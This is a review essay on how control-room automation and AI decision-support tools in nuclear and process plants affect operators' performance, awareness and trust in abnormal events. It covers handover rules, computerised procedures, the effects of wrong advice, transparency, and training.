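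Automated procedures can also pause and explain why. In *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Bisio and Bloch (2023) tested a prototype at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology that carried out procedure steps and responded to small deviations from what was expected. Fernandes and colleagues, who include Bisio, report that operators liked the automation for long, routine sequences but tended to take back control of the more critical ones. Operators valued that it stopped when a disturbance interfered with the procedure. It also showed them what it had detected, and its position in the procedure helped them diagnose the event.

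The prototype avoided the worst feature of the Oskarshamn handover by giving the operator an explanation along with the task. It also gave operators time to evaluate the situation before they stepped in. But Bisio and Bloch were assessing their own design and tested it in a normal operating procedure, so the favourable reactions may not extend to a serious disturbance. Pausing also suits only tasks that can wait, such as a start-up sequence, which can stop between two valves. When a water-level controller pauses, it in effect hands control back to the operator.

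### Taking on more

The French N4 reactors went furthest in expanding the role of computers in emergencies. The four units, connected to the grid between 1996 and 1999, had fully computerised controls, including the accident procedures. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Feedback from computerized plants* calls this a world first. The computer selects the emergency procedure from the measured state of the plant, so the crew can start responding before they have identified the fault. This helps greatly when a diagnosis would be slow or wrong. But the computer, rather than the crew, now makes the first important decision.

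In 2000, Tasset and Labarthe reviewed French experience with the N4 control rooms. According to Fernandes and colleagues, Tasset and Labarthe judged the approach successful overall but found that crews had trouble understanding and using the logic of the procedures. The strategy on the screen sometimes did not fully fit the situation as the operators saw it.

One such case arose at the Civaux 1 reactor on 12 May 1998. The unit was already shut down when a pipe 25 centimetres in diameter cracked, according to Global Chance, a French campaign group, which lists the event as level 2 on the seven-level international scale. ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, recorded that the damaged part was an elbow in the circuit that cools the reactor after shutdown. The operators wanted a better result than the active procedure offered, so they decided on actions it did not require. They had to work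 outside the computerised system to take these actions, which took extra time.

Tasset and Labarthe also saw signs of the opposite problem, in which operators who were in doubt relied too much on the system and accepted its recommendations. Both reactions can arise when operators can't follow how the computer chose a procedure, because they then have no good way to check whether it fits. Operators who are confident in their own view of the plant work around the system, and those who aren't go along with it, largely regardless of whether the computer is right.

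Departing from a procedure can be the right decision. Massaiu and Holmgren (2017) studied Swedish crews in complex simulated emergencies and counted how often they deliberately took actions that their current procedure step did not direct. Fernandes and colleagues report that 67 per cent of these departures had positive consequences. A system that blocked every departure would therefore have prevented more good decisions than bad ones, although the figure doesn't show how serious the remaining third were. A design like the N4's should let crews leave the prescribed path quickly and keep the screens useful to them after they do.

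Civaux also shows a difficulty for any design that changes its behaviour when a plant leaves normal operation. A leak in a reactor that has already shut down causes neither a scram nor a turbine trip, so an automatic system that relied on those two events to detect an emergency would have carried on as before.

### Changing only what the screens show

If designers doubt both that the crew is ready to take over and that the automation can act, they can keep the tasks as they are and change the information the crew sees. NuScale planned to do this in the unfinished control room design it described to O'Hara and Higgins in 2016. If one reactor tripped, that unit's alarm system would go into a special mode and automatically silence its alarms so that operators could concentrate on the more important ones. The large overview display would then rearrange itself to suit the cause of the trip.

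The plan makes sense for that plant. NuScale intended to run up to 12 reactors from one room with a minimum crew of six licensed operators, so noise and searching at one unit could distract the crew from the other eleven. The plant could also tolerate a little delay from a badly chosen display, because natural circulation cools each reactor and the pool that holds the reactors can absorb their heat for more than 30 days after a loss of power. The general guidance for a significant problem was to put the plant in a safe condition, usually by shutting it down.

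The display still has to match the event. If the software mistakes the cause of a trip, operators will see a clear display of the wrong problem, and silencing alarms may remove one that would have alerted them to the mistake. They also have to navigate a new layout just as the work becomes urgent.

In the N4 control rooms, by contrast, operators always have the same interface, whether the plant is in a normal or an emergency state, an associate project manager told Tech Monitor, a trade publication. An alarm adds a list of what they must do and a graphic to help them locate the problem. Operators can therefore use their viewing habits from routine work in an emergency, but the screen may show less of what they need. A compromise is to reserve one fixed area for information about the event and leave everything else in its usual place.

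### When to hand back and when to keep control

The argument for handing control back to the crew is that designers built and tested the automation for certain conditions, and nobody knows how it will behave beyond them. But a handover adds to the crew's workload when the disturbance has already given them several urgent tasks. Both concerns can apply to the same event, so the designer has to compare the risk of the automation failing to work properly with the risk of overloading the crew.

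Let q be the chance that the automation handles a task wrongly in the new conditions, d the chance that the crew notices this in time, and r the chance that the crew fails when it has to do the task itself. If the automation hands back at once, the chance of failure is r. If it keeps the task, failure requires the automation to be wrong, and the crew either to miss the error or to notice it and then fail at the task:

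chance of failure if the automation keeps the task = q × [(1 − d) + d × r]

Keeping the task is safer as long as q is below r / [(1 − d) + d × r]. The table shows this limit for invented values.

| Crew fails after taking over (r) | Crew notices an automation error in time (d) | Keep the automation if its chance of being wrong is below |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 26% |
| 15% | 80% | 47% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
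| 5% | 80% | 21% |

Even fairly doubtful automation is worth keeping if a sudden takeover would be difficult, but it has to be much more reliable if the crew is ready to take over. In these examples, a display that raises the chance of noticing an error from 50 to 80 per cent roughly doubles the doubt a designer can accept. The formula favours the automation because it treats a late takeover as no harder than an early one. With a brittle controller, the crew's chance of failure rises the longer the automation stays in control, so the limit on acceptable doubt should be lower than the table suggests.

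The clearest reason to hand control back to the operator is that a reading the controller depends on is wrong or has changed its meaning, as in the steam leak, because the controller will then probably do the wrong thing. Handing back control is also reasonable when the process moves slowly, the operator has been following the work step by step, or the plant can stay stable while the crew catches up.

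An automated function is better left in control when designers have tested it for the disturbance, its measurements are still sound, and harm would come faster than a person could take over. Reactor protection meets all three conditions. An ordinary controller may meet them in only some disturbances, so a single rule for every scram would sometimes be wrong. A separate rule for each disturbance would fit better but be much harder for a crew to remember.

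Automation's role can change during an event. It can keep a task for the first few minutes, show what it is doing, and return the work in parts at points where the plant is stable. The French half-hour follows this order on a large scale, with automation acting first and the crew taking manual action after it has had time to diagnose. Designers can also make a handover easier before anything goes wrong. NuScale's start-up plan divided the work into sequences and had operators verify each one before starting the next, so they would be fairly well informed if something failed partway through.

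The crew has to know which rule the designers chose for each system. In the first minute after a scram, a start-up program may have disengaged, a level controller may still be running, and a protection system may have just started its pumps. An operator who assumes that all three follow the same rule could neglect a task that the automation has stopped doing, or interfere with one that it is already doing correctly.

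## Does automated help improve the handling of abnormal events?

After a scram, the crew still has to work through its emergency procedures, whatever the ordinary controllers do. Software can help without controlling anything, by bringing up the right page, reading the instruments or checking whether a step is complete. Other software suggests what has gone wrong and what to do about it. Both kinds have improved performance in simulated accidents, but researchers have mostly tested them with students, and in cases where the software was correct.

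### Three types of computerised procedure

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sorts computerised procedures into three types in its Standard 1786. A step in such a procedure might require the operator to check the water level in a steam generator and start a pump if the level is below 20 per cent.

- A Type 1 system shows the text of the procedure on a screen, perhaps with links to other procedures. The operator reads the level from another display and starts the pump.
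- A Type 2 system also uses live plant data. It can show the level beside the step and work out whether the pump needs to start. It may give access to the pump's controls, but it can't send the command itself.
- A Type 3 system has controls built into the procedure. The operator can start the pump from the step, or the system can run a whole series of steps automatically.

The standard reserves automatic sequences for steps that need little oversight and that operators have the training to carry out by hand.

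The three types can also fail in different ways. If a Type 1 system fails, the crew loses the text and turns to paper. A faulty Type 2 system can show that the level is fine when it is not, and a faulty Type 3 system can leave the pump off.

*A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) divides the same range into six levels. It places the main boundary where the system first gains authority to act, because the operator then changes from controller to approver. But a system can mislead a crew without that authority, so serious problems can begin below this boundary.

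### Better performance with less awareness

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, compared paper procedures with two computerised versions during a simulated steam generator tube rupture. In this accident, a tube breaks and radioactive water from the reactor's cooling circuit leaks into the steam side of the plant. If operators respond too slowly, the water can escape through relief valves or overfill the steam generator.

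The participants were 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects who had never operated a plant. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each handled the accident with all three procedures, in random order. The electronic version put the paper pages on a screen and added links, like a Type 1 system. The computer-based version also brought up the readings and equipment needed for each step, which makes it closest to Type 2. Neither version carried out any actions.

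Once in each run, the researchers froze the screens for three minutes and asked about the state of the plant, what it meant and what would happen next. The table shows how each computerised version compared with paper.

| Measure | Electronic version | Computer-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 6.6 points higher | 21.9 points higher |
| Workload score | 0.45 lower | 1.06 lower |
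| Correct answers about the present state | 9 percentage points lower | 19 percentage points lower |
| Correct answers about what would happen next | 4 points lower (not significant) | 18 points lower |
| Correct answers overall | 5 points lower (not significant) | 17 points lower |

The students' understanding of what the readings meant did not differ significantly between the procedures. Qing and colleagues think this was because all the students already knew the main plant systems.

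The gain in performance is hard to interpret because the researchers do not explain how they calculated the score. The drop in workload is also limited, since only physical demand differed significantly when they analysed the six parts of the workload questionnaire separately. The students had less searching and switching to do, but there is little evidence that the thinking became easier.

The computer-based version gathered what the students needed on one of four screens, so they paid less attention to the other three, which may explain their loss of awareness. The loss may do no harm as long as the procedure calls for the right information, but it matters more if a second fault appears on a screen the procedure does not use.

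In *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023) tested all three types in the IEEE standard, including one that could carry out actions itself. They randomly assigned 27 people, mostly interns at Idaho National Laboratory, to one type each. On a simplified reactor simulator, the participants started up the plant and responded to a loss of feedwater, in which they had to diagnose the fault and shut the reactor down. They attempted each scenario three times.

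| Measure | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: revenue from electricity | $35,072 | $124,141 | $85,608 |
| Loss of feedwater: actions taken | 54 | 39 | 34 |
| Loss of feedwater: seconds to finish | 540 | 535 | 493 |
| Both scenarios: workload out of 10 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Both scenarios: self-rated awareness | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

Type 2 users earned significantly more than Type 1 users during start-up and reported the fewest unwanted plant trips overall. They also rated their awareness during start-up higher than Type 3 users did. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the "sweet spot" because it gives people live information but leaves the actions to them.

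The results for the abnormal event are weaker. Participants felt less busy with Types 2 and 3 than with Type 1, but they did not finish significantly faster or more often. Type 3 users took fewer actions than Type 1 users, which could mean they worked more efficiently or checked less. Each group had only eight to ten people. The researchers also analysed repeated attempts by the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

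The two experiments' results also seem to conflict on awareness. Awareness fell from Type 1 to Type 2 in the tube-rupture experiment, but the Idaho participants' overall ratings did not differ significantly. One reason may be that Qing and colleagues tested what people knew, whereas Hall and colleagues asked people to rate their own awareness, and people can't account for things they never noticed.

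### When the procedure system is wrong

Neither experiment included a faulty procedure system. Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2018), in *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System*, describe a pilot study from 2016 that did, at a training simulator. The system was that of the AP1000, a reactor with a highly digital control room, and it normally shows live data and assesses each step. The researchers tested three failures:

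- The automatic check of each step gave wrong results.
- The automatic marker of the operators' place in the procedure failed.
- The whole system was lost, so the operators had to change to paper.

According to Fernandes and colleagues, the operators always checked the steps themselves, whatever the system indicated, but still sometimes missed wrong indications. Such errors are especially hard to notice when the system wrongly shows what the operators expect. For example, a crew that has just started a pump expects the water level to recover, so a false message that it has recovered looks like confirmation, whereas a false message that it is still falling would probably make them look again.

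A second check is therefore weaker protection than it seems, because the operator looks at the instrument after the system has suggested an answer.

When the marker or the whole system failed, some operators also struggled to recall which step they had reached. Operators who use paper often write notes and times on their copy as they go, so they have a record if they are interrupted. An automatic marker gives operators less reason to keep such a record. A crew that resumes at the wrong step may repeat or skip an action.

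Fernandes and colleagues take this as a hint of over-reliance, but it is reasonable not to memorise something that the system normally tracks. The larger problem is that the operators lost the record when they lost the system. This was a pilot study, so it can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

Operators may also stop using a backup as their trust grows. When Bisio and Bloch first tested their automated procedure at Halden, they also gave each operator a paper copy. Fernandes and colleagues report that most operators began by checking the system against the paper, but stopped once they had seen it work as expected and found the important information on the screen. Stopping these checks saves effort in routine work but removes one way of catching a wrong indication later.

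### When the procedure does not fit the accident

A procedure system can work as designed and still lead a crew through the wrong steps. On 14 March 1993, a steam generator tube broke at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The emergency procedure used radiation alarms to identify this kind of accident, but twice the crew reached the relevant step when the monitors were not in alarm.

The operators' training had stressed strict compliance, and at first they followed the procedure closely. They eventually recognised the rupture anyway and switched to another procedure, which gave them another chance to diagnose it. A Type 2 system would have correctly reported that there was no alarm, while a Type 3 system might have continued down the wrong path.

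*Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) describes how researchers at Halden recreated this problem in a full-scope simulator. Nine of 14 Swedish crews departed from the prescribed path to reach the right recovery procedure. In this and another difficult scenario, most crews that made their own decisions succeeded, while those that followed the procedures strictly typically ran out of time.

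The researchers then tested five American crews from three plants. In one scenario, the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat. The two crews that followed the procedures most strictly spent 118 and 137 minutes cooling the reactor with emergency injection, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the other three. The two strict crews also cooled it too far, which threatened the integrity of the reactor vessel. The researchers had designed the scenarios so that literal compliance would cause trouble, so the results do not show that strict crews do worse when a procedure covers the emergency well.

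Massaiu and Holmgren studied six Swedish crews and found that 67 per cent of departures, including steps taken early, had good effects. Massaiu's preliminary figure was about 60 per cent. Crews that made many departures performed no better or worse than crews that made few, but crews that performed better overall had a higher share of departures that worked.

Massaiu attributes the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents. Simulator training usually concentrates on the first hour or so, when the procedures are most detailed. Crews need to interpret and improvise more after that.

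Crews departed from procedures only when they saw a reason to, so the 67 per cent figure does not measure how often procedures are wrong. But fully automating the procedures would prevent good departures as well as bad ones.

It is therefore safer to automate steps that designers have analysed for the specific accident, and to let operators add a step or take one early. Operators also need to know what the steps are for. Massaiu and Holmgren's study included a digital tool that showed the procedure's broad purpose and the plant's status relative to it.

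Choi and Kim recommend less automation for emergency procedures than for normal ones, to keep the operator involved in fast, high-stakes decisions. They add that operators of some small reactors have time to decide. One Korean design, SMART, can remove heat from the reactor for 72 hours without operator action. However, Choi and Kim did not test their recommendation with operators, and a need for speed can also be a reason for more automation. Their case is strongest when an accident may differ from the one engineers wrote the procedure for.

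### How an AI adviser works out what to recommend

Unlike a written procedure, whose steps are fixed, an AI adviser can base its recommendations on the plant's current state. Some earlier advisers relied on fixed rules. In a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, 32 graduate students used software that helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. According to *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the software reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent. The 2012 experiment did not measure situation awareness.

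In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built an adviser that could handle uncertainty about the cause of a fault. They tested it on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The plant had 80 alarms of varying importance, along with irrelevant ones that added to the confusion.

The adviser looks for readings that contradict each other. For example, nitrogen keeps up the pressure in a tank, and the flow should be high enough when its control is on automatic. If the flow is low, something has failed. The adviser then estimates the probability of each possible fault, using a model that the researchers built from the physical equations of the process. It scores each action by its expected utility:

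EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

Here, a is an action and h is a possible fault. P(h | evidence) is the probability of that fault given the readings, and U(a, h) measures how good the result of the action would be if h were the real fault. The adviser adds up the results for all possible faults and recommends the action with the highest total.

The next table uses invented numbers for a low nitrogen flow. At first, the adviser assigns a probability of 70 per cent to a control failure and 30 per cent to a supply failure. Ten seconds later, the flow has not recovered, so the adviser changes the probabilities to 10 and 90 per cent.

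| Action | Utility if the control has failed | Utility if the supply has failed | Expected utility at first | Expected utility ten seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the flow by hand | 100 | 20 | 76 | 28 |
| Switch to the backup supply | 60 | 90 | 69 | 87 |

The best action changes from setting the flow by hand to switching supplies, although the utilities stay the same.

This method produces only a range for a setting, such as a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which learned by trial and error in simulation, picks an exact value, such as 5.6. The adviser uses this value only if it is within the range, so the less transparent program can't override the physics-based model.

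### Results from the formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 48 volunteers, mostly students, and many of them were taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. Everyone had on-screen procedures for the alarms, and 25 people also had the adviser. They faced three scenarios:

- The automatic nitrogen control failed, so they had to set the flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. They had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce a pump's power so that the tank pressure did not drop too fast.
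- A temperature control failed. Only a field operator could repair it, and the participants had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

People with the adviser responded significantly faster in the first two scenarios. One measure was how long they took to switch the nitrogen valve to manual, but the adviser recommended this action, so a faster time mainly shows that people followed the advice promptly. They also did better on a performance measure based on how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm, which is better evidence that the advice helped. In the third scenario, the groups did not differ significantly, perhaps because participants handled this more complex task in very different ways.

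During each scenario, the researchers asked participants about the state of the plant and what would happen next. The group with the adviser scored lower overall but apparently did not feel less aware, since the two groups did not differ significantly when they rated their own awareness afterwards.

Abbas and colleagues analysed 47 participants from the same experiments and report that the adviser increased awareness, which conflicts with the other account. Since one group scored lower on questions asked while they were working, it would be unsafe to assume that the adviser improves awareness in general.

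The evidence on workload is also mixed. The adviser reduced frustration, but overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Mietkiewicz and colleagues still conclude that workload fell, partly because the group with the adviser had a lower heart rate. That difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another).

A follow-up study, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), accounted for each person's readings before the test. Average pulse was seven to nine beats a minute lower with the adviser, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.148). Of the other measures, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly, but pupil size did (p = 0.003). Pupils widen with mental effort, and during critical alarms they were about 3.3 millimetres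 across with the adviser and 3.5 to 3.6 without it.

The pupil result probably reflects some reduction in effort, but it is less certain than the p value implies. The analysis treated each person's three scenarios as independent, although a person's pupil measurements tend to be similar from one scenario to the next. Pupils also respond to light, and the two groups may have looked at different parts of the display. The follow-up is also not an independent repeat of the experiment. Its pulse analysis used 93 readings, which matches three from each of the 31 people whose smartwatch data the researchers analysed in 2024.

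### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance may explain the loss of awareness. The participants' quick responses do show that they relied on the adviser, but relying on good advice is sensible. The responses do not show how much the participants trusted the adviser or whether they would have rejected a bad recommendation.

The adviser was not always right at first. In the second scenario, it diagnosed a failed nitrogen control, then corrected itself about ten seconds later and recommended the backup supply. In the third, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which could not solve the problem, and then told the operator to call the supervisor. The group with the adviser still did better in the second scenario, so the brief mistake there seems to have done little harm. None of the three scenarios tested an adviser that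 kept giving a wrong diagnosis.

That omission matters for deciding whether to install one. Let u be the chance that operators handle an event successfully without advice, c their chance with correct advice, and w their chance with wrong advice. The adviser improves the overall chance of success only if the probability that it is right is above:

(u − w) / (c − w)

Suppose operators succeed 80 per cent of the time without advice and 95 per cent of the time with correct advice. The table shows how accurate the adviser must then be.

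| Success with wrong advice | The adviser must be right more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 57% of the time |
| 40% | 73% of the time |
| 20% | 80% of the time |

The formaldehyde experiments compare operators who had no advice with operators whose advice was mostly correct, so they give almost no information about how often operators succeed when the advice is wrong. A loss of awareness would probably lower that success rate, because an operator who knows less about the plant is less likely to spot the mistake. The adviser would then need to be more accurate to be worth having.

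The relevant accuracy is the adviser's accuracy in abnormal events. An event outside the adviser's model might make bad advice more likely, but operators might also find such an event harder to handle without advice. Measuring only how often the adviser is right would miss this added difficulty.

The 2024 adviser was a specialised model of one process, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate newer AI tools are, though its effect on people may apply more widely. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using such advice mainly when operators lack the time to work through ordinary procedures, and encouraging them to use those procedures when they can. Correct advice probably helps most under time pressure, but that is also when operators have the least time to notice wrong advice.

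## How can design and training keep trust suited to changing conditions?

An operator with only seconds to act can't check every piece of advice, so most of the judgement about when to check has to be in place before the emergency begins. Designers and trainers can try to support that judgement by showing what the automation is doing, having operators do the task themselves from time to time, exposing them to failures in training, or warning them when the plant has moved beyond what the automation can handle. The aim is to keep trust calibrated as conditions change, and making operators suspicious isn't enough to achieve that.

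### Showing what the automation is doing

When an automatic controller slowly opens a feedwater valve to make up for a leak, the water level alone doesn't reveal the leak. If the display also shows that the valve is 80 per cent open and marks its usual position at 50, the operator can tell that water is going somewhere it shouldn't. Human-factors researchers call such a display transparent.

Control-room researchers usually call automation "transparent" when operators can see how it works. In some other fields the word means nearly the opposite, that users hardly notice the system. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call these two meanings "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". They point to emails showing that developers deliberately chose "seeing-through" transparency for MCAS, the system involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

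Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported the most realistic tests, three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, the displays revealed the work of small automatic devices spread through the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning explain elsewhere what these devices do:

- Interlocks block actions in safety-critical situations.
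- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep values within set operating limits.
- Protections keep values within set safety limits.
- Programs switch a group of components on or off in a fixed order.

Crews performed better when they could see these devices at work. In the third experiment, dedicated displays showed what the automation was doing as it carried out procedures, but the displays did not improve performance.

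The difference may lie in where operators had to look. A display can show a controller's action beside the valve it moves, but a separate display for procedure automation is one more thing to watch. Crews may also have had less to learn from that display, because they know what a procedure is for and can see the plant respond to each step, whereas they can't see an interlock working until it blocks a command.

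The third experiment was probably the 2009 Halden study in which automation started up the whole plant. If so, the crews were new to such automation, and the researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty. A modest benefit could have gone undetected among so many changes.

Ship's navigators can benefit from seeing how an autonomous system makes its decisions. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a 2024 dissertation that draws on this research, transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload. However, the navigators' task was to interpret the display, whereas the Halden crews had to run a plant.

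Seeing how automation works does not guarantee better-calibrated trust. The 2025 paper *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, raised situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) also note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with advice.

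Explaining an automated adviser's recommendations can improve operators' decisions overall while making them more likely to accept its advice, including when it is wrong. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without an explanation, operators accept 70 of the right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 80 good decisions. With an explanation, they accept 79 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so they make 87 good decisions. If operators kept accepting advice at these rates in an emergency, the explanation would lead to fewer good decisions once fewer than about 47 per cent of the recommendations were right.

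An explanation that is always on display also takes attention. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on computer tasks, with a system that could take over work when it estimated they were overloaded. In some sessions the display showed what the automation was doing and why. This raised workload (p = 0.002) and did not significantly raise trust (p = 0.098). The aviators also understood and predicted the situation better without the explanations. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations selectively or on request.

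Letting people choose the level of transparency does not seem to improve their decisions, though. In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues that used a task with uninhabited vehicles, people used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but they did no better when they chose the level themselves than when it was fixed. The reason to offer explanations on request is therefore that they save attention.

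Few researchers have tested explanations on control-room operators. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) analysed 25 studies published since 2015. Twelve dealt with trust, seven with explanations, and only three with trust, explanations and situation awareness together. Researchers typically measured trust by questionnaire or interview, asking, for example, how far people trusted the system's suggestions. High reported trust would be a bad sign if the suggestions were wrong.

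### Returning the task to the operator

Displays help only if operators look at them. An operator who has not controlled a process for hours has little reason to follow it closely. A period of manual control gives the operator a reason to do so, and also refreshes some of the skill that Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation to test whether temporarily returning a task to manual control affects how well people monitor its automation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice when the automation failed. They completed three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then returned them to the automation. In another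 group, only participants who had been missing too many failures did so. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

All participants were poor at catching failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. Two groups then handled the gauges manually for a period, and after the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than before.

The participants were not professionals, and the researchers followed them for at most 40 minutes after the manual period, which is a small part of a control-room shift. The gain may have come because ten minutes of manual work drew people's attention back to the gauges, or because it reminded them what an engine fault looks like. The difference matters because a nuclear operator who controls a healthy plant by hand for ten minutes gets only the first benefit.

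Both methods of choosing who should take over worked, one using a schedule and the other using scores of how well operators catch automation failures. The schedule suits a control room better, because a year may pass without a failure to score. However, it shouldn't return a task during a disturbance, when the operator already has too much to do.

Asking operators before automation takes over a task probably helps keep their trust appropriate. In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, the automation sometimes took over only if the aviator agreed and sometimes took over regardless. When the aviators had a choice, they understood the situation much better across the handover, and their reliance on the automation was better calibrated. They also spent less time watching a task that the automation was already doing. These were handovers to the automation, however, and nobody knows whether consent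 helps as much when the operator takes the task back.

O'Hara and Higgins conclude from the wider literature that adjustable automation helps operators recognise failures and recover from them, but they call the research limited. A manual period also carries a risk that doesn't appear in a flight simulation, because an operator who is out of practice may upset a process that the automatic controller was holding steady. The operators who most need the practice are also the most likely to do this.

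### Letting operators meet failures in training

Simulator training can expose operators to failures they would not see in a plant that is running well. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested such training with 24 people who ran a simulated process with an automated aid for diagnosing and managing faults. The aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but the training did not remove the risk of following a wrong one.

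People who had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses still relied on it to raise an alarm. In a 2006 paper, the same three researchers found that people who had met wrong diagnoses did not look at the process more often while the aid was silent.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), then tried the reverse with 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated air system. Everyone was warned that the diagnostic aid might fail, but in one group's training it also failed to report two of ten faults. In the test, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

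| Failure in the test | Only warned about failures | Met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault: students who overlooked it | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault: students who overlooked it | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis: students who followed it | About 74% | About 74% |

A warning alone did little to help students catch the first fault the automation missed. By the second, the group that had only heard the warning had almost caught up with the group that had practiced, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Training therefore lets operators experience their first missed fault in a simulator instead of the plant, which matters a great deal if the first one in the plant could be serious. But practice with missed faults did nothing to protect the students from a wrong diagnosis.

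Training operators on automation that misses faults may leave them more vulnerable to wrong diagnoses. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people on a simulated process for three and a half hours, with automation that was fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned to expect failure when the system reported nothing, and took any diagnosis as a sign that it was working. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more operator errors than missed faults did.

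Training on one kind of failure is therefore a poor substitute for training on another. This selectiveness is partly useful, because an operator should be able to distrust an alarm without rejecting a sound diagnosis from the same system. But trainers have to cover every important function, and they can't rehearse a failure nobody has thought of.

One bad experience with an aid can have a lasting effect on how people check it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), gave 88 engineering students a similar aid and told them all to check its diagnoses. The first diagnosis was wrong for half of them. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones.

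Among the students who worked longest with the aid, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but those who had met the early failure still checked 97 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 per cent for the others. A trainer who relied on trust ratings would have concluded that the early failure no longer affected them. But the experiment lasted only two hours, and a crew may go a year between similar failures.

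Checking the readings is not always enough, either. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of the four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Training that rewards operators for opening the right displays could miss this problem. Asking them to state a reading aloud before they accept a diagnosis might catch it, although none of these experiments tested that.

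*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that automation bias, the habit of following automated cues instead of checking for oneself, affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments with students support a weaker claim, that experiencing a failure makes the same kind of error less common for a while.

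### Signalling the limits of the automation's competence

A signal that came on whenever the plant left the conditions the automation's designers had planned for could help operators choose better moments to check the automation. Those conditions might be a range of pressures and flows for a controller, while for a machine-learning diagnostic program they are the situations in its training data.

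Readings that are each within their normal range can still form a dangerous combination, so checking them separately is not enough. In steady running, the level in a steam generator tends to rise when more water enters than leaves, but in the steam leak it rises while the plant is losing water. The rising level and the water loss may each look unremarkable, but they rarely occur together.

A common way to detect such a combination is to measure its distance from past data while allowing for how the readings normally move together. For two readings, the formula is:

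d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Here, x is how far the level is from its average and y is how far the water balance (inflow minus outflow) is from its average, both in standard deviations. The correlation between them is r, which we can suppose is 0.9. If both readings are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is 1.5, which is ordinary. If the level is 1.5 above average and the balance is 1.5 below, d is 6.7, and the software should signal that conditions are unfamiliar.

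A signal that the plant has left its planned conditions is hard to use because such departures are rare. Suppose the software checks once an hour and wrongly gives the signal in one check out of 1,000, while the plant leaves the planned conditions once in two years. Two years contain 17,520 hours, so operators would see about 17 or 18 false signals for every real one and would have good reason to ignore them. A stricter threshold would reduce the false signals but miss more real departures.

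A program may report 95 per cent confidence in a pump fault because that is the best match among the faults it has been trained to recognise. If its training data contained no steam leaks, the figure is of little use in judging whether the problem is a steam leak.

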